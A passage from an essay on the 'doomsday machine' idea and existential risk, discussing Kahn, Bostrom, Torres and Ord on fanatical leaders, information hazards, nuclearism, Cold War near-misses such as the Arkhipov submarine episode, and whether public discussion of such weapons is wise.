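Hitler is the obvious test of whether a fanatical leader would use a doomsday weapon. Bostrom cites the recollection of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, that Hitler heard during the war that a nuclear chain reaction might run out of control, and that this may have further dampened his enthusiasm for an atomic bomb. In March 1945, with Allied armies inside Germany, Hitler ordered the destruction of the country's own factories, bridges and supplies, and Speer worked to stop officials from carrying out the order. Speer's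 recollections are self-serving, but historians do not doubt that Hitler gave the order. The same man could be put off by a threat to the planet while he expected to rule it, and be ready to ruin his own country once he had lost. Germans were protected in 1945 partly because Hitler needed other people to obey him, and an automatic weapon would remove that protection.

Isolation matters less, even though Kahn's point about angry bystanders is weaker for a government with few friends to offend. Torres argues that North Korea's leaders, if rational, are unlikely to start an all-out nuclear exchange, because the resulting famine would threaten their control over territory. A few ordinary bombs that can reach an enemy's cities protect such a regime at much less risk to itself. China, which Kahn thought the most likely builder, tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, promised never to use nuclear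 weapons first, and kept a small arsenal for decades.

The weakest part of Kahn's argument is its assumption that a contented owner stays contented. He thought the Soviet Union had too much to lose, but it collapsed about thirty years later. According to a source that Bostrom cites, the plotters of the attempted coup in August 1991 held all three of the briefcases that Soviet leaders would have used to authorize a nuclear launch. A doomsday machine would pass to whoever took power, including people nobody would have trusted with it.

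Contented governments may also risk catastrophe out of fear of a rival. In 1942 Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the American project would have done if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of this, and removing the doubt would have taken ten more years. He thinks they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. He sees a similar pressure in a race to develop machine superintelligence, where the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing to a less careful rival.

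Nobody in Bostrom's story wants to destroy the world. In the introduction to his book, Ord likewise blames "flawed decision-makers" for the dangers of the Cold War and credits luck for humanity's survival in 1962. In a later paper, Torres proposes combining the study of omnicidal people with Luke Kemp's work on "Agents of Doom", the powerful organizations that would be most responsible for a catastrophe. The history of the doomsday machine supports giving these organizations more attention, because everyone known to have worked on anything like such a machine was an official, an officer or a weapons scientist of an established state.

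### Should anyone talk about it?

Lilienthal complained in 1950 that Szilard and his colleagues might be giving the Russians ideas, and Kahn was once afraid that some colonel would ask for his machine. Bostrom (2011) generalized worries like these in *Information Hazards*, which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes several of his categories. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an idea that is already known.

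Lilienthal feared an idea hazard, and Kahn's colonel would have been an example of an attention hazard. History gives some support to the case for silence, since designers of the largest Soviet bomb later said that speculation in the foreign press had partly inspired them. Discussing a dangerous idea can also do harm if it reaches just one receptive listener, while a warning has to persuade many people before it does any good.

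Silence is hard to keep, though. Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make and Szilard is the first to realize it. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he explains why they should, and explaining spreads the secret. Other people will reach the same insight anyway. When many people can each publish on their own, the decision in effect falls to whoever is most inclined to speak, so even a very unwise disclosure becomes likely.

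These difficulties apply more strongly to the strategic idea behind a doomsday machine, because it needs little expertise. Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, Teller joked about a bomb that would kill everyone. A government that wanted to use the threat would also have to explain it to its enemy, so keeping the idea secret would give no protection once someone was ready to act on it.

The case for warning the public is that people cannot learn about extinction by experience. Bostrom argued in 2002 that we cannot wait for a visible demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration "might itself be the end". He wanted the public to know enough to debate what to do. Secrecy also protects those who already hold the weapons. In 1979 the American magazine The Progressive published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge by the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote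 the article, argued that secrecy let the nuclear establishment "conduct business as usual".

Official silence was a poor way to handle the effects of smoke. Cutler's 1958 warning to Eisenhower led to no public debate. That debate began only when scientists outside the war-planning staffs published their calculations on nuclear winter.

Morland was right about secrecy, but he did not need to publish design details to make his point. Szilard explained the strategic argument to a national audience without a blueprint, and including one would not have made it clearer. The idea is worth discussing in public, but the discussion should leave out design data.

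### Is revulsion enough?

Nearly everyone who heard Kahn's briefings rejected the machine, but that reaction is not universal enough to rely on. Schubert's team also surveyed 183 Americans, and almost 80 per cent thought human extinction would be bad, while about one in five did not say so.

The bigger difficulty is that revulsion against the machine did not extend to the nuclear arsenals. In 1986 the two superpowers together had about 70,000 warheads, more than enough to devastate civilization, and kept many of them ready to launch. Kahn's machine was a single object whose only purpose was to threaten the world's destruction, so his audiences could see what they were being asked to accept. Governments acquired the arsenals one missile or bomber at a time, each for a military reason that sounded sensible to the people approving it.

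The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the lawyer Richard Falk used the word "nuclearism" in 1982 for a psychological, political and military dependence on nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that states with this dependence experience disarmament as a threat to their identity. If that is right, a nuclear-armed state can be sincerely horrified by the thought of extinction and still keep the means to cause it, because it would feel less secure without them.

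Revulsion at destroying the world also does not prevent accidents. Torres imagines that 500 people each have a button that would destroy the world, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that somebody presses one within ten years is then over 99 per cent.

In October 1962 the crew of a Soviet submarine near Cuba, overheated and short of oxygen, mistook American signalling charges for an attack. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the captain ordered the firing of a nuclear torpedo and that the political officer agreed. On any other submarine in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it, but Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. Much about the episode remains uncertain. Ord also says that Kennedy had promised an all-out attack in answer to any nuclear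 weapon used against American forces, which overstates what would have followed, since Kennedy's public pledge concerned missiles launched from Cuba. Still, the crew could come close to starting a world war without wanting one.

Scholars still disagree about how close the Cold War came to disaster. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Kennedy thought the missile crisis alone had carried a risk of between one in three and one in two. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the probability had always been very low. Both sides are explaining the same single outcome, the absence of nuclear war, and neither attributes it mainly to revulsion. Waltz, for example, credited the fear of retaliation.

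In a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller doubted that existential risk was a useful concept. He preferred Kahn's approach of "thinking the unthinkable", which meant planning how to rebuild after a war that had killed perhaps a quarter or half of humanity. He thought this might be politically easier than trying to prevent the disaster. By Parfit's reasoning, such plans could be extremely valuable, because most of what is at stake depends on whether the survivors recover. But they would be useless if a doomsday machine went off, because nobody would survive to carry them out.
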